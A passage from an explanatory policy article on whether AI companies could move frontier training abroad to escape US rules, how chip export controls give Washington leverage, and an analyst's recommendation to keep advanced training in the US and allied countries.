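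But Washington could use its control over the chips, and over the American companies that run many foreign data centres, to obstruct a move abroad. Whether it would do so is a political question. An administration that thought training dangerous enough to ban at home would have little reason to approve chips for the same training run in Abu Dhabi, while an administration that had adopted weak rules reluctantly might welcome an American company building there.

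The critics' concern about China is a separate problem from relocation. If American rules slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek or Moonshot could catch up without any American company moving. That would be a drawback of regulation, but the remedy would be an agreement with China or tighter chip controls, not concessions to keep OpenAI in San Francisco. People can confuse the two problems when a company threatens to leave, because the company may be right that a rule would help its foreign competitors even if it is very unlikely to move.

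Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying less powerful computing to other partners. She names Britain and Australia as places that could relieve American shortages of electricity and land. Under such a policy, more American training might well happen abroad, but with Washington's consent.

The United States has the most control over developers while only American companies can supply the chips they need. Egan warns that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain outside US control. At present Huawei cannot make enough chips even for Chinese customers, so a developer that left the United States would still have to buy from Nvidia. If Huawei or another foreign supplier could equip a site the size of Colossus 2, a company willing to give up its American customers would have much less reason to stay.
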